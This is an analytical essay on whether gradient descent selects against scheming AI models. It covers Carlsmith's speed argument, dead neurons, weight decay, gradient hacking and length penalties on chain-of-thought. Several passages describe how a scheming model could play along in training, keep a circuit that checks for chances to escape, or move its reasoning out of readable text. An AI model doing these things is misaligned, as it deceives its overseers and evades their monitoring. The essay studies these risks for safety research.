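Scheming may also have an advantage, because many different goals would lead a model to scheme and training could settle on a simple one. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of a model's parameters, or a million in a model with a trillion. A simpler goal would then save no more than that, and some of his other estimates put the saving nearer 100 parameters. He thinks it would be strange for such a small saving to outweigh a 0.1% loss of computation.

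The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them requires guessing how much each matters in training. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A model might do the extra reasoning alongside useful work, or remember its conclusion instead of rederiving it for each input. He doubts that training is sensitive to such small differences. The length of the scratchpad, where a model writes out its reasoning, or the point at which developers stop training could easily matter more. He calls this looseness "slack", meaning the extent to which training doesn't relentlessly push a model to perform as well as possible.

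He also distinguishes two ways training could favor speed. Extra reasoning might lower the model's reward, or gradient descent might favor fast computation even when the reward is the same. Dead neurons are mainly relevant to the second possibility.

### The inference from dead neurons

If training leaves a quarter of a layer's neurons dead, it seems unlikely to select against 0.1% extra computation. Few writers on scheming make this argument, or use pruning or duplicate neurons to argue either way about whether training selects against waste. Carlsmith mentions none of these in his discussion of speed.

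A quarter of one layer is a much smaller share of a whole model. In Rnj-1, just over 1% of all feed-forward neurons are dead. If feed-forward blocks do half of the model's arithmetic, the dead neurons take up about 0.5% of it, five times Carlsmith's figure. But other models, such as Llama-2-7B, seem to have almost none. The premise is therefore true of only some models, and where it is true, the margin is smaller than the single-layer figure suggests.

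### What the loss measures

Dead neurons don't lower performance, and a language model's loss has no term for running time. Adding one wouldn't affect how an ordinary dense network trains, because its running time doesn't depend on its weights, so the term would have no gradient.

Deleting a dead neuron leaves the loss unchanged, so a training process that responded to the smallest difference in performance would select against the neuron no more than a less sensitive process would. Dead neurons therefore can't show how small a difference training responds to.

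Training pushes against extra reasoning only to the extent that it displaces useful computation. Suppose a network can perform 10,000 steps and a hard problem needs 9,995 of them. A schemer that spends ten steps deciding to play along has 9,990 left and fails. If the problem needs only 2,000 steps, the extra ten don't affect the loss.

| Kind of waste | Changes running time? | Changes predictions? | Push from the ordinary loss |
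|---|---|---|---|
| Dead neuron | No, since the matrices keep their size | No | None |
| Useless text in a written chain of reasoning | Yes | No | None, unless the reward includes length |
| Extra reasoning that displaces useful steps | No, within one pass through the network | Yes | Against it, in proportion to the performance lost |

Dead neurons would be poor evidence even if training did favor speed, because speed can mean different things. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, a post about which circuits training might prefer, defines speed by depth, the longest chain of steps from input to output. A circuit of depth 10 can contain a calculation of depth 9 that always gives the same result. Removing that calculation would not make the circuit shallower, so a preference for shallow circuits gives no reason to remove it. Similarly, a dead neuron always outputs zero and sits beside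 live neurons in its layer, so it does not lengthen any chain.

Gradient descent might still favor short chains of steps, because more weight settings can implement them. In a network with ten layers and residual connections, which let a chain skip layers, a chain of ten steps fits in only one way. A chain of five steps can occupy any five of the ten layers, which gives 252 arrangements, and two independent five-step chains can be arranged in 63,504 ways. If training tends to find solutions that many weight settings share, it would disfavor long sequences of extra reasoning. Idle neurons are not evidence for or against this, because they take up width, not depth.

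*Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* also discusses a preference against circuits with any part that gives the same output on every training input. The idea is that a deceptive program needs a test for whether to defect, and in the simplest case that test comes out negative throughout training and positive later. Dead neurons do rule out this preference in ordinary training, which leaves thousands of neurons at zero on all its data.

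Even so, such a test is unlikely to be hidden in a dead ReLU neuron, because training can't build a new function in one, and weight decay gradually shrinks the weights behind whatever function it had before it died.

### Would training reuse the parts of a schemer?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that gradient descent would remove a model's secret plot to kill people, because the circuitry behind it "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance" (quoted in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*).

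Dead neurons weaken the general argument that training selects against waste. A network would lose nothing by changing them, yet gradient descent leaves them alone, because it can put a part to better use only if a small change to that part immediately lowers the loss. But a plot that shapes a model's behavior in training has to run on active neurons, which do get gradients, so the argument is stronger for active neurons than for dead ones.

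*Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* objects that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. It suggests that the brain probably edits desires with a cruder method than gradient descent. The objection therefore concerns future AI systems that learn more like brains, and leaves open whether the argument is right about language models.

Someone might also argue that idle neurons make scheming cheaper, because a schemer could reason in the spare capacity without displacing anything. There are several reasons to doubt this:

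- Dead ReLU neurons can't learn the extra reasoning, because they get no gradient.
- They are mostly in early layers, which deal with individual words.
- Spare width doesn't supply extra steps, so a model that runs out of depth gains nothing from it.

Neurons that fire rarely are a better candidate, since they can still learn.

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, takes the strongest position against any kind of hidden waste. It concerns a part of a network that tries to steer training towards its own goal. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, so if a part makes the network's answers worse, training alters that part's internal weights, its inputs, its outputs and the parts of the network that use those outputs. The post concludes that gradient descent "leaves no slack".

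Dead neurons are compatible with this conclusion because they don't make the answers worse. The conclusion covers parts of the network that raise the loss, and a schemer that performed as well as an honest model would have no such parts.

Conjecture concedes that a harmful part could survive an entire training run where the loss is extremely flat, but expects better optimizers, which adjust for the shape of the loss, to remove such parts. Dead neurons give some reason to doubt this. Rescaling the gradient cannot help a dead ReLU neuron, because its gradient is exactly zero. Muon gave very small updates to some neurons whose gradients were not zero, so an optimizer can be better overall and still fail to train parts of the network.

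### Training doesn't plan ahead

Gradient descent also doesn't account for later needs. Reinforcement learning agents lose the ability to learn new targets because the current loss doesn't reward keeping that ability. Conjecture similarly argues that a part of the network can't "bargain" with gradient descent by raising the loss now in exchange for lowering it later.

The same limit applies to scheming. The power a schemer might gain after training has no effect on the loss, and neither does the harm it would do then, so training can't select for or against a schemer on those grounds. The schemer has to perform at least as well as the alternatives during training, or be close enough that training does not distinguish them.

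### Pressure on parameters

Gradient noise and weight decay favor simpler networks, since they can make neurons vanish or merge. This is evidence that training selects against some kinds of excess.

The forces behind stochastic collapse act on weights and leave the running time unchanged, so in Carlsmith's terms they are evidence about simplicity, not speed. He thinks simplicity slightly favors schemers, because a schemer can have a simpler goal. Stochastic collapse therefore doesn't support the argument that selection for speed disfavors schemers, and it could even slightly support the view that training favors them.

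Pressure to use fewer parameters could also work against scheming, because the extra reasoning needs weights to carry it out. Carlsmith acknowledges this, noting that the split between speed and complexity may not be the right one. Suppose a model has a dedicated circuit that checks for a chance to escape and never finds one on any training input. If the model would behave the same without the circuit, the loss does nothing to maintain it, and weight decay would gradually erase it.

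Weight decay would not remove the circuit if the model also used it for something else. A model that can plan and judge evidence for ordinary tasks could use the same weights to look for a chance to escape, and training on the ordinary tasks would maintain those weights. Weight decay therefore works only against circuits that have no other use, and Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that it doesn't reliably pick out even those.

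The number of possible weight settings also matters. Suppose the extra reasoning behind scheming requires each of 100 weights to lie within a particular tenth of its usual range. Only one setting in 10¹⁰⁰ meets this condition. If a billion different goals would lead to scheming, that multiplies the number of suitable settings by only 10⁹. On these made-up numbers, schemers would still be far rarer than models that go straight to the task. This assumes that scheming needs those 100 weights in addition to the ones other models need. If reasoning from a long-term goal replaced a large set of memorized rules about what earns reward, scheming might need fewer specific weights overall.

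### When computation has a price

People who propose favoring fast models to counter scheming generally don't assume that training already favors them. *Deception I ain't got time for that* proposes modifying training to favor programs that use less computation, because deceptive programs use some of their computation for planning. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* suggests adding a loss penalty for a growing network's size, average number of activations, or depth.

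The penalty on activations resembles the one Cetin and colleagues used, which silenced most of their model's active neurons. Training can therefore sharply reduce activity once the loss penalizes it.

Reasoning models are a better test of whether training selects for speed, because they write a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token takes a full pass through the network, so running time depends on how much the model has learned to write. If training selected against wasted time in general, it should remove useless text.

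*Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a model trained to approve or reject loan applications, with rewards based on a hidden rule such as approving only Canadian applicants. After training, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. When the experimenter forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

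The post concludes that most of the reasoning text was left over from training. It attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format, but the experiment did not test this, and some of the text may have helped. The reward didn't depend on length, so useless text didn't lower a model's score.

Other reasoning models show the same pattern. They often write words like "Wait" and then try a different approach. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing the internal signal behind this behavior roughly halved its rate and left accuracy unchanged in several model families.

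When the reward does include length, models write less. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the simplest version:

reward = 1 − γ × number of tokens, if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

With a per-token penalty γ of 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens receives a reward of 0.8, and ten extra tokens lower the reward by 0.001. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning without a length penalty produced the longest reasoning. Penalizing total length shortened reasoning by over 56% on average.

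These penalties can also remove useful reasoning. In the same comparison, penalizing every step by a fixed amount severely lowered scores on hard competition mathematics. Spreading the penalty evenly over the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens, while the paper's own method reached the same accuracy with 3,486. Carlsmith similarly thinks that deliberately putting models under time pressure is feasible but could make them less competitive.

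Developers now have several such methods. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares a fixed limit on length, a target length given in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. The last method comes from the team behind the Kimi models. Where developers use these methods, training selects against long reasoning, but only because they added an incentive to shorten it.

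A length penalty applies only to the tokens a model writes, not to computation inside a single forward pass, where the loan model could do most of its work. The penalty might therefore push scheming out of the written text, where people could read it, without removing it. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* advises against such penalties because they would reward a model for packing hidden reasoning into fewer tokens.

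### How small a cost can training detect?

Since dead neurons can't be used to measure slack, Carlsmith's doubt has to rest on other evidence. Cetin and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much performance a model would lose with 0.1% less computation. Their models without an activity penalty scored 40.4% with 0.5 billion parameters and 49.1% with 2 billion, a gain of about 4.35 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, a model 0.1% smaller would score about 0.006 points lower. Losing computation steps may hurt more than losing parameters, so this only indicates the approximate size of the effect.

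Random variation easily hides such a small difference. If a model succeeds on about half of its attempts, the number of attempts needed to tell two success rates apart is roughly

attempts with each model ≈ 2 ÷ (difference in success rate)²

Detecting a difference of 0.006 points between two models takes around 500 million attempts with each, compared with 20,000 for a difference of one point. Gradient descent doesn't compare finished models like this, but a weak, steady signal still has to add up over many steps before it stands out from the noise. In pretraining, the model's prediction of every token is scored, over hundreds of billions of tokens, so pretraining can pick up smaller differences than reinforcement learning that gives one score for a long attempt. Either would select against sabotage that lowered performance by a full point much more easily than against a brief decision to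 play along.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* quotes Carlsmith's 0.1% figure and guesses that speed costs don't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. To test this, it proposes starting with a model that writes a short passage of scheming at the beginning of its reasoning, then training it about as much as R1-Zero with a mild length penalty. The post estimates a 75% chance that the scheming would survive, because training has slack and explores alternatives poorly. It does not report running the experiment.

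Poor exploration matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries. Suppose a model makes three attempts at a problem, of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, and adds ten tokens of scheming to each. The differences in length between the attempts stay the same, so a reward based on those differences puts no pressure on the ten tokens until the model leaves them out of some attempt.

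Even so, the post lowers its estimate of the chance that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold will be schemers, from about 25% to about 15%. The reasons have little to do with speed. Models learn most of what they know from human text, in which agents that pretend to be helpful while scheming rarely work hard at mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning then mostly teaches better ways to solve such problems, and according to the post, little in current rewards would favor scheming.
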